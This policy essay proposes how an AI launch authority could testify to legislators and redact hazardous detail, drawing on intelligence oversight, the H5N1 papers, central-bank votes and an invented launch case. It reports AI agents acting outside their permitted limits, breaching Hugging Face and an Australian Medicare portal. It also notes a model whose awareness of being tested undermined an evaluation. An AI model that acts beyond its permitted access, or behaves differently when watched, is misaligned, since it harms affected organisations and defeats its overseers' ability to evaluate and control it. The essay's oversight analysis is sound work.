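Legislators who oversee spy agencies already question officials about information that must stay secret. In the US Senate's intelligence committee, founded in 1976, agency heads first answer general questions in open session. The committee then moves to a closed session, where members can hear classified details that they must not repeat. It may later publish a report, once the agencies have removed what they consider secret. In December 2014, after months of arguing with the government over deletions, the committee released a summary of about 500 pages from its study of the CIA's detention and interrogation of prisoners. The full study ran to more than 6,000 pages.

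The known weakness is that members may learn of a problem they cannot speak about. In 2011 two of the committee's members, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of a surveillance law, but they could not say what the interpretation was. Wyden predicted that when Americans found out, "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in open session whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not say so, because the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was classified. Senate rules let the intelligence committee vote to disclose classified information, but most of its members supported the programme,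 so Wyden and his fellow member Mark Udall would almost certainly have lost. Three months after the hearing Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents that revealed the programme. Clapper apologised, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection.

Secrecy can also leave a legislator unable to judge what he has heard. In 2003 officials briefed Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, on an earlier surveillance programme and barred him from discussing it with staff or lawyers. He wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate the programme under those restrictions, and put a copy of the letter in the committee's safe. Test results for an AI model would be at least as hard for a politician to assess alone.

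An AI authority's overseers could reduce both problems without disclosing anything hazardous. Technical staff with clearance should attend every closed session. Any member of the committee should also be able to publish a standard sentence saying that, in her view, the authority's public account of a named launch is materially incomplete. The sentence would give no details, but journalists and other legislators would know which launch to ask about. If the authority learned that one of its public answers was false, it would have to withdraw the answer publicly, even when it could not give the true one.

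### How AI companies answered in 2026

On 10 August 2026, the Texas Democrat Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. They asked both companies to release detailed logs of what the AI agents had done.

OpenAI replied late and in part, on 31 August, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). It wrote that its engineers were building a way to shut AI systems down automatically, which it had already described in a public report, but it did not send the logs (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine records of the attack under supervision for six days. Casar objected that the records had not been released publicly,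 and that the researchers themselves could not rule out errors in their analysis, which they had done partly with AI.

Anthropic also withheld its logs and, in Casar's view, failed to answer most of the questions fully. In Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he singled out three:

- how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside the area it was confined to
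- whether Anthropic had told any government body, affected party or the public
- which of the company's internal systems a compromised model could reach

The first needs a number and the second little more than a yes or no, so secrecy is a poor reason for leaving them out. The third would guide an attacker, so it is better suited to a closed session. The logs also belong there, because they may contain working attack methods.

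Casar had little leverage, since his party was in the minority and individual members cannot compel a reply by letter. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, had more when he opened an investigation in September. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and gave it 16 questions to answer by 1 October (CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*). A company spokesman responded to questions from Hawley and another senator by pointing out that OpenAI had already published a detailed report (Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026)). That reply directed the senators to topics the company had chosen instead of the ones they had asked about.

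The Australian Parliament learned more by asking in person. In June an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Sam Altman declined to appear before the inquiry and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

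Kwon apologised to the 12-member committee in Sydney on 6 October. When members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said he thought staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, which was "not good enough" (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he also agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Companies rarely volunteer such admissions in press releases. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, and Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the same for his company. Orr also testified that a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar breach of Australian government systems.

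Kwon and Orr spoke for their companies' management and were not there to explain what an oversight body had known or advised. A member of the SSC could have told the inquiry whether OpenAI had informed the committee about the Medicare breach before September, and whether any member had urged the company to tell Australia sooner. The nearest precedent for such an appearance is Kolter's court testimony.

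### A specification for an AI authority

A law setting up an AI authority could fix the terms on which it answers legislators.

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who appears | The chair and at least two other members in rotation, with the head of the testing staff |
| How often | Twice a year, and within 60 days of any contested launch decision |
| Format | No statements read aloud; each legislator may follow up |
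| What a witness may decline in public | Hazardous detail, trade secrets, applications still under review, and names behind a vote while the law keeps them private |
| What she may not decline | Vote counts, the number of formal and informal delays, whether staff objected, whether the authority received a warning |
| After a refusal | She states the ground at once, and the authority answers in closed session within 14 days |
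| Who reviews the refusal | A cleared reviewer whom the legislature appoints, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, within 30 days |
| Public record | A transcript, with the number of questions declined and the ground for each |

Members should take turns attending, because requiring dissenters to attend would identify them on a panel that withholds their names for a few years. Any member who appears should be ready to explain the minority's reasons as well as the majority's. The authority should not review its own refusals to answer, because it would be deciding whether information that embarrasses it counts as secret. Letting the legislators decide also has a drawback, since a committee majority that favoured a company could approve refusals without scrutiny.

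The 60-day hearing is the most demanding rule. If contested launches came every month, members would spend much of their time preparing testimony, and the legislature could reasonably hear several cases in one session.

Applying most of these rules to a committee inside a company would require legislation, and a government would struggle to impose them on a company based abroad. The SSC could still accept an invitation from legislators, as ECB presidents have done four times a year without a treaty obligation. It could begin by answering the questions in the table that a witness may not decline.

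## Leaving out hazardous details while keeping the reasons

A body that leaves something out of a written decision should tell its readers why, just as a witness who declines a legislator's question should give her reason. Officials often say only that the material is "sensitive", which can mean that publication would endanger the public, reveal a company's trade secrets or embarrass somebody.

### Danger, trade secrets and embarrassment

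Hazardous detail, such as a working way round a safeguard, puts people outside the company at risk, sometimes for decades, which can justify withholding it for as long as the danger lasts. A trade secret, such as the recipe for training a model, is worth money to rivals, but in a fast-moving industry it probably loses most of its value within a year or two. Commercial harm can justify a delay, or a deletion of the kind that European medicines regulators make in their reports. An embarrassing fact hurts only the people whose work it shows in a poor light, and that doesn't justify withholding it, because exposing poor work is one of the reasons to publish.

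President Obama's 2009 order on classified information barred officials from classifying information to hide violations of the law or prevent embarrassment. Such a ban is hard to enforce, because the person with something to hide often decides what is secret. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government and asked for the accident report. The Air Force claimed that the report would reveal secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted this claim, though no judge had checked it against the report. A daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy in 2000. It described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. A federal appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have been genuinely worried about revealing details of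 the plane and its mission.

The grounds for withholding details also overlap. Suppose a software update disables a safeguard and nobody notices for nine days. Publishing this is dangerous while the safeguard is off, but once engineers have repaired it, the remaining objection is embarrassment. It therefore helps to ask whether the company would still object if the fault were fixed.

It also helps to ask whether the company would publish the same kind of detail if it were flattering. System cards often report that a safeguard stopped 99% of attacks. If a company publishes that figure but withholds an 80% rate as hazardous, it may be right, since revealing a weak safeguard invites attacks. But it should have to make that argument to someone who can see both figures.

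### Sorting a launch file

How much a document helps an attacker depends on what they could find out without it. The table sorts the usual contents of a launch file on that basis.

| Item in the file | Help to an attacker | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The standard applied, and whether the model met it | Very little | Publish |
| The risk level, the vote and the reasons on each side | Very little | Publish |
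| The type of test, who ran it and the number of trials | Very little | Publish |
| The share of attacks that succeeded | Some, if the same safeguard protects a model already on sale | Publish, as a range if necessary |
| The kinds of request that a safeguard handles badly | A lot, until the developer fixes it | Publish after the fix |
| Exact prompts, attack code, laboratory protocols and dangerous model outputs | A great deal | Cleared reviewers only |
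| Training methods | Usually little, but rivals would gain | Withhold while they have commercial value |

Even the first rows carry a slight risk. If a developer announces that a model has reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks, thieves learn which model is worth stealing. OpenAI published that about Astra, and presumably judged that customers and governments needed to know.

The success rate of attacks is the hardest detail to classify as safe or unsafe to publish. If one attempt in 33 gets past a safeguard, an attacker expects to need about 33 tries, and if three in ten get past it, he expects to need three or four. Once the model is on sale, he can measure the rate himself in an afternoon, so publishing it helps him little. If the body has refused the launch, outsiders cannot try the model, so the rate is useless to an attacker unless the same safeguard protects another product.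 The body can therefore often publish more about test results when it refuses a launch than when it approves one.

In practice, authorities do not always publish even the safest items. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models and has not specified its criteria for doing so. If that is right, the government is withholding the information that would help an attacker least, which developers need in order to know what they must fix.

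### How harmless items add up

A published figure that looks harmless can let readers work out a withheld one by subtraction. Suppose a statement reports that a safeguard stopped 96% of 500 attacks, spread evenly over five subjects. It gives the results for four subjects, which had two failures between them, and withholds the fifth as too dangerous to publish. Readers can calculate that there were 20 failures in all, so 18 of the 100 attacks on the fifth subject succeeded. Statistical offices have long known this problem from tables about small towns and single employers, and they withhold a second figure so that the subtraction no longer works.

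Documents published at different times can also reveal hazardous details when read together. If a report in March lists twelve safeguards and a report in June lists thirteen, an attacker learns what the developer thought was missing in March and may look for products that still run the older version.

The best-known test of this argument came in 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written the article from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The government argued that the combined information was secret even though the separate parts were not, and a judge blocked publication. About six months later a newspaper printed similar material, and the government dropped the case.

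The argument for withholding a fact because it could be hazardous in combination with others is sometimes correct, but it could apply to almost any fact. A body that accepted it in general terms could refuse to publish anything. Anyone who makes the argument should have to identify the other facts, at least privately to a reviewer, and explain how they fit together.

### Techniques for holding something back

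The simplest technique is to describe the dangerous passage in more general terms. A report can explain what went wrong by stating that "testers got past the safeguard by spreading a forbidden request over several conversations" without reproducing the conversations. Summaries fail when they are too general. "Testing identified some areas for improvement" is safe to publish but doesn't explain the decision. A reasonable check is whether a reader could tell from the summary what result would have changed the decision.

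Success rates can usefully be published as ranges instead of exact values, provided the required standard is one of the boundaries. If a model had to stop 95% of attacks, a range of 95% to 99% shows that it passed, but a range of 90% to 99% conceals whether it did. The body should also set the ranges before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to choose one that makes the result look better.

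A range should come with the number of trials, which is harmless and often matters more than the score. If a safeguard stops all of 100 attacks, and the attacks are independent, the true failure rate p could still be as high as the value that solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 3%. (The 0.05 is the usual convention: a failure rate above 3% would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty.) Readers who see only "no failures" will probably take it for something better than that.

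Marked redactions, with a reason beside each, suit a document whose argument mostly survives the cuts. Readers can see where something is missing and judge how much it matters. However, the reasons tend to become a stock phrase, such as "security", repeated down the page. Redactions can also fail technically. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, filed a court document with black bars over several passages. Reporters copied the text under the bars and learned that prosecutors believed Manafort had shared polling data with a Russian associate.

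Delaying publication is the right technique for a weakness that somebody can repair. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, usually gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The fixed date matters because a company that could postpone publication indefinitely would have less reason to hurry. Delay doesn't help when the details stay dangerous. A method of producing a weapon never becomes safe to publish, and a trick that works on one language model sometimes works on others, including models with openly downloadable weights that nobody can recall.

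The remaining material should be kept from the public, but somebody outside the body ought to see it. A cleared reviewer, meaning an outsider bound by a duty of confidentiality, can read the unredacted record and publish her own verdict. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the qualities such people need: expertise in the particular danger, the ability to keep information secure, and the habit of looking for ways someone could exploit a system.

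The scheme they propose also shows how easily different reasons for secrecy get mixed. It sends evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, other developers and independent experts. Details of how companies train and use their models go only to governments, because they are commercially sensitive. So commercial secrets reach fewer people than dangerous findings. That may be sensible, since rival developers can use a warning to protect their own models, and the scheme gives information only to developers that contribute some. Several contributors to the proposal worked at Google DeepMind, which has commercial secrets to protect. The researchers concede that the two categories overlap, since a technique for making a model behave well is both a commercial asset and a safety measure.

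Cleared review can fail in several ways. The company may pick a friendly reviewer or show her too little, and the public cannot check her work. She may also find that the evidence supports no verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page listing the outside testing group's assessments, records that the group declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted the tests would show much. Publishing "no verdict" with the reason gives an attacker no useful information and keeps readers from assuming that a reviewer who was involved also approved.

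### The bird flu papers

The closest precedent for a disputed decision about hazardous detail is the US government's review of two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people but has killed nearly half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science* on how such a virus might come to spread through the air between mammals, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one on the same question to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups.

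The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work, with access to those details for cleared readers. It could not compel them. Both journals held the papers back, but wanted the government to set up a way for legitimate researchers to read the full versions. In January the board published its reasoning in both journals.

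Neither part worked as the board intended. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and *New Scientist* had reported them, so the gist was public before the board gave any advice. Officials also could not build the system for sharing the full text. Hundreds of researchers and health officials in many countries had some claim to see it, and American public-records and export laws made it hard to give it to some of them and refuse it to the rest. In February 2012 a meeting of experts at the World Health Organization preferred full publication after a delay, partly because it thought selective sharing was impractical.

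The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to recommend that *Nature* publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12–6 to recommend that *Science* publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. Its public statement gave the count and the majority's reasons. The majority found that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It also cited new evidence suggesting that knowing the genetic changes could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains, and said that international cooperation on flu depended on sharing such knowledge. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had insisted that he obtain an export licence.

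Many flu researchers welcomed the reversal, but Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, objected. In a letter to the NIH that soon leaked, he argued that the organisers had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured publication. The NIH rejected the charge. Outsiders could compare the board's stated reasons with Osterholm's account of how it had reached them, but they could not check either because the meeting had been closed.

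The leaked letter became one of the fullest accounts of the opposition inside the board. If the board had published the minority's reasons next to the vote, as the Australian central bank now does in its minutes, readers would have had the argument about the risk itself, and the letter would have added less. Still, the public reasons seem to have served their main purpose. Without any of the disputed details, anyone could see which facts the majority thought had changed between December and March, and could ask whether those facts justified the change of mind.

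In the failed sharing scheme, the board recommended access for approved researchers before anybody had decided who would approve them, under what law, and who would keep the document. An AI authority should appoint cleared reviewers before its first dangerous file arrives. If it waits, it will probably have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

### What the current rules require

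California's AI safety law, SB 53, has the clearest rule on redaction. Since January 2026 it has required developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new one, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe the "character and justification" of the redactions in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

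SB 53 does not include embarrassment among the permitted reasons for redaction, and developers must describe each cut, so they cannot delete text silently. The law also lists public safety and trade secrets separately, so a careful developer would say which one it relies on. Enforcement is the weak part, because the company decides on its own cuts and does not have to show anyone the full text at the time. The attorney general might obtain it later in an investigation, but an investigation usually needs some sign that something is wrong, and that sign may be in the redacted text.

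A company must publish the report when it releases a model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it delays or abandons on safety grounds. California would not have required OpenAI to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra merely because the company held the model back.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a full report on the risks of each of their most capable models. The public gets a summary only if, and to the extent that, publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not mark where they did so. An official can compare the summary with the original, which nobody in California routinely does. But a Californian reader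 at least learns that something is missing. A good rule would give officials the full report and require companies to mark what they remove from the public version.

ARI's proposal for a federal law is closer to the European model. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI has taken over their own research, and within four business days on important changes. The regulator would keep these reports confidential and publish one combined report a year. Safety frameworks and the test results of released models would be public. The law would cover only companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. ARI describes these as a handful of companies. Combining the figures of so few companies protects them poorly. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the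 sum of the other two, while the public learns only the average.

None of these rules settles how much a company must say about a particular test. STREAM, a voluntary standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, does so for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies, and reduced the standard to a three-page template. A report that follows it explains:

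- what ability the test measures and how that ability relates to a real threat
- how the testers built and scored the test
- how hard they tried to draw out the model's best performance
- how the model scored, and how people or other models scored on the same test
- how the results affected the company's judgement of the risk

Almost nothing on that list would help a poisoner. The list is similar to the upper rows of the launch-file table, and its existence weakens the claim that a company cannot discuss such tests in public. The sample test question could be riskier to publish. STREAM asks for it so that readers can judge how difficult and realistic the test is. A developer could replace a dangerous question with a harmless one of the same form and difficulty, and ask an outside specialist to confirm that the two are comparable.

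### The terms for assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside organisations are a trial of cleared review at an AI company. Its earlier terms were much stricter. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire on safety practices, *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company wrote that outside evaluators needed its approval to publish findings from pre-release testing. It published excerpts of their reports by agreement and had the final say on what went into its system cards.

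Apollo Research got better terms from OpenAI, where it will place six people for four months. It will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. Under the disclosure terms, reprinted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its working conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the deal.

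The unfavourable-finding clause makes the ban on redacting material to avoid embarrassment part of a contract. Apollo can check compliance because it knows what was redacted and can tell whether the stated reason is plausible. It cannot publish the redacted passage, but it can say that the evidence was central to its conclusion, which will lead readers to suspect that the redaction hides an unfavourable finding.

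Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from having rumours published as findings. But if only the employee can substantiate a warning, the public might learn only that OpenAI did not confirm some information.

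Restrictions on access are harder to police than restrictions on publication. OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company agreed not to withhold data merely because it might be unfavourable. But Apollo cannot judge the reason for withholding a file it has never seen. Assessors must also involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them without OpenAI's approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that staff "help you find your blind spots", and that no assessor could read the company's internal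 messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support much of its criticism. Altman promised "employee-like" access in September, and Transluce, another of the four, says its access does not amount to that.

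The argument became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving his team the access it had agreed to, and had interpreted the whole assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. He said the assessors had transcripts, monitoring systems and contact with staff for OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted that neither man had named a specific request OpenAI refused. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

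A log of requests would settle much of this, and Transluce negotiated for one. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it promises to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may say so if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction applies whatever the findings, so it keeps harmless results from the public along with dangerous ones.

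Disagreements about access or redactions go to an OpenAI contact, then to executives and the SSC, and Transluce can also take them to the SSC directly. The SSC will receive the unredacted report, which gives it a source of information other than OpenAI's staff, something it has seemed to lack. But the SSC has published almost nothing about its own decisions.

| Arrangement | Accepted grounds for withholding | What the public learns about the gaps | Who sees the full text |
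|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The character and justification of each cut | The company, which must keep it for five years |
| EU code of practice | Weakening of safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Nothing, unless the company chooses to mark them | The AI Office |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect Apollo's conclusions | Apollo |
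| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Requests that OpenAI declined, and any meaningful effect on the conclusions | Transluce and the SSC |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written six weeks before the deal, warned that such work "may not amount to much" without enough access, enough resources and some influence on real decisions. The deal's redaction terms are good by industry standards, but the December dispute suggests that access was the weaker part of the agreement. Fair rules on what an assessor may publish are of little use if she sees only what the company has chosen to show her.

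### Confidential files at the Bank of England

The Bank of England has handled confidential files for longer. Warsh left the board of its Prudential Regulation Authority out of his proposals for the MPC. When he wrote, the board oversaw about 1,700 banks, insurers and other firms. If the public learned that it was debating whether a particular bank had enough capital, depositors and lenders might panic and bring on the failure the board was trying to prevent. The authority therefore had to speak mainly to the firm itself.

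Warsh still wanted the board to publish the standards it expects firms to meet and its general approach to supervising them, and to keep its records and release them after 20 years. The Financial Policy Committee, which watches the whole financial system, already published statements after its decisions, a record of its formal meetings and a twice-yearly report on financial stability. Warsh thought this was enough for the time being, because transcripts would reveal facts about individual firms even after a delay, and he suggested revisiting the question in three to five years.

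His argument depends on a danger that most launch decisions don't pose. A bank can collapse because people hear that its supervisor is worried. If an authority delays an AI model, the company loses sales and perhaps some of its share price, which is ordinary commercial harm. The closer parallel to a bank run is a weakness in a model that millions of people already use, because publishing it could start attacks. In that case the authority should tell the company first, as a bank supervisor would, and tell the public after the weakness is fixed.

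Warsh's advice on redacting the MPC's transcripts suits a launch body better than his advice on bank supervision. He proposed that a strengthened secretariat recommend standards for redaction, and that the Bank redact only in extraordinary cases, for instance where information was still proprietary, confidential or under active consideration. Otherwise he wanted "a strong presumption in favour of full disclosure". Such a presumption is useful in doubtful cases because whoever wants a redaction has to justify it.

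### A rule for redaction

A rule for an AI authority can draw on all of these arrangements. The company or a member of the authority's staff proposes each cut. The proposal covers a particular passage, names one ground (danger or trade secrets), and describes the harm that publication would cause. If the proposer claims that the passage is dangerous only in combination with other information, the proposal must identify that information. Nobody may propose withholding a whole document or a whole part of the statement of reasons. If an honest explanation of the standard or the disputed question would be hazardous, the authority writes that part in more general terms.

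Before publication, an official of the authority who took no part in the launch decision rules on each proposal to withhold a passage. A technical specialist helps her judge claims of danger, and a lawyer helps with claims about trade secrets. The panel's members should not decide, since some of the passages will make their own reasoning look bad. The company should not decide either, which is the main change from SB 53. If the official cannot tell whether a trade-secret claim is sound, the passage is published within a year. If she cannot tell whether a passage is dangerous, it is withheld until the reviewer has read it.

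The reviewer can be the same person who checks the authority's refusals to answer legislators, helped by a technical adviser. She reads the full record within 30 days and publishes her own verdict on whether the redacted statement gives a fair account of the decision and whether anything was cut to avoid embarrassment. Her powers should depend on why a passage was withheld, because a court can compensate a company for a lost secret, but nobody can recall a published method of attack. She can order the release of a passage withheld as a trade secret, after giving the company a week to go to court. For a passage withheld as dangerous, she can only recommend release, and the authority has to reply in public.

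The reader sees a note at each gap. In an invented case it might run:

> *Withheld: about 200 words and one table, on the requests that got past the safeguard. Ground: danger to the public. The passage was one of the minority's main reasons for wanting a delay. The authority will look at it again on 1 June 2027.*

The note gives the place and rough size of the cut, so readers can't mistake a large cut for a minor one. It also shows whether the missing passage affected the decision, which readers most need to know and can't tell from a plain black bar. The review date prevents a passage from staying secret through neglect after the danger has passed. The authority should also publish each year the number of passages withheld on each ground and the number that the reviewer challenged.

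The procedure would take time but need not delay a launch, although companies will complain that it would. The official decides only on a statement of a page or two and a longer technical report, since most of the file is never published. The reviewer works after publication, so her 30 days add no delay.

Occasionally the note itself would do harm. If it revealed that the authority knew of an unrepaired flaw in a product on sale, attackers would start looking for the flaw. American intelligence agencies handle the same problem by refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists, and critics have complained for decades that they do so too readily. In such a case, an authority could leave out the note until the company repaired the flaw or 90 days passed, whichever came first, but only if it told the reviewer the same day. The annual count would still include the passage.

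## A worked example: publishing one disputed launch decision

The authority, company, model and test results in this example are invented. Suppose a country has an AI Launch Authority with seven members, each with one vote and a single fixed term, and no developer may release a powerful model there without its permission. Such powers were still only proposals in the United States in late 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* described a draft that would let the government block a model if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

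In early 2028 a company called Ostrel applies to release its model Ostrel 5. The model is good enough at biology to be useful in a hospital laboratory, and perhaps to help someone make a weapon, so Ostrel has added a safeguard that checks conversations and blocks dangerous requests. The Authority requires such a safeguard to stop at least 95% of attempts by skilled outside testers.

Eleven testers made 400 attempts to get past the safeguard. They spent an hour or two on each of 360 attempts, and the safeguard stopped 351 of them. They spent several days on each of the other 40, spreading their requests over many sessions, and the safeguard stopped all 40. Staff had planned 100 of these long attempts, but Ostrel wanted a decision by mid-March. Three members want the remaining 60 finished before release, and four are willing to have them finished afterwards.

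### The statement on the day

> On 14 March 2028, the Authority voted 4–3 to let Ostrel release Ostrel 5 with limits. The other three members preferred an eight-week delay. A safeguard against biological misuse must stop at least 95% of attempts by skilled outside testers. Eleven testers made 400 attempts, and the safeguard stopped between 95% and 99%. In 40 of the attempts, testers worked for several days, as a patient attacker would, and none succeeded. Members agreed on these results but disagreed about whether 40 long attempts were enough. The majority judged that the limits cover the remaining doubt, while the minority wanted 60 more attempts before release. One of our testing staff objected in writing to the release. We do not know how well the safeguard would hold against people with months to spare. Ostrel may sell access only to customers whose identity it has checked, may not offer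 the model for download, and must tell us within 72 hours if anyone gets past the safeguard. An outside team that has not tested the model before will make the 60 further attempts by 9 May, using methods it chooses. If two or more succeed, we will suspend the release.

This covers the seven parts of a statement of reasons in about 190 words, roughly the length of the summary the Bank of England published with its 5–4 vote in November 2025.

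The first sentence has to state exactly what the Authority allowed. When Anthropic announced a six-week delay on 30 November 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a postponed release, while KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* described postponed training, which is a very different decision.

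The short version should also include any conditions on the decision. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) described its 12–6 vote on Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper in two documents. The short statement (NSABB, 2012) gave the count and the majority's reasons. The longer *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012) also gave the minority's reasons and added that the paper needed scientific clarifications before publication. Anyone who read only the short statement would have thought the majority had approved the paper as it stood.

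### The votes and the reasons

The Authority publishes the count and two paragraphs of reasons with the statement. It withholds the names for two years, but members' financial interests are already public.

| Option | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 0 |
| Release with limits | 1 | 4 |
| Delay | 2 | 3 |

> *The majority.* We would release the model now, with limits. The safeguard beat our standard over 400 attempts and never failed in the long ones. We have ordered 60 more long attempts, which will reduce the remaining doubt. Waiting for them would keep the model from hospitals and laboratories for eight weeks, and we can shut off access within a day if we are wrong. We put the chance that two or more of the 60 succeed at 10%, and the chance that Ostrel reports a breach of the safeguard by 14 September at 30%.

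> *The minority.* We would have delayed the release for eight weeks and made the same 60 attempts before it. Forty attempts without a success cannot rule out a failure rate of 7%, and our standard allows 5%. The same four people made all 40, so they may share a blind spot. They stopped at 40 because of the company's timetable. Checking a user's identity does not stop a colleague from borrowing the account. We put the chance that two or more of the 60 succeed at 35%, and the chance of a reported breach by 14 September at 70%.

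The minority's 7% comes from solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05, on the usual assumption that the attempts are independent. Lowering the figure to 5% would take 59 clean attempts. The majority does not dispute this arithmetic but thinks the limits make it safe to find out later.

The condition for suspending the release follows from the same arithmetic. If one of the 60 new attempts succeeds, the safeguard will have failed once in 100 attempts, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7%. Two failures would raise that upper limit to about 6.2%, above what the standard allows, so the release would be suspended. A safeguard that really failed 5% of the time would trigger the suspension about four times in five.

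### What the vote gap signals

The average vote is

(4 × 1 + 3 × 2) / 7 = 10/7 ≈ 1.43

The decision scores 1, so the gap is +0.43. Higher scores mean more caution here, so a positive gap suggests that the next decision may well be stricter, which would take only one member changing their mind. Gerlach-Kristen (2004), in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, found that investors' expectations seemed to adjust to similar information in the Bank of England's votes.

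Central banks' records give some idea of how well a split this wide predicts a later change in policy. *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy* (Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal, 2012) examined meetings that left the interest rate unchanged although at least a quarter of the members dissented. At the next meeting, the rate moved in the direction the dissenters wanted in 54% of cases in Britain and 80% in Sweden, with three other countries in between. The Czech central bank's anonymous vote counts were about as informative as full records, so the Authority gives up little predictive value by withholding names.

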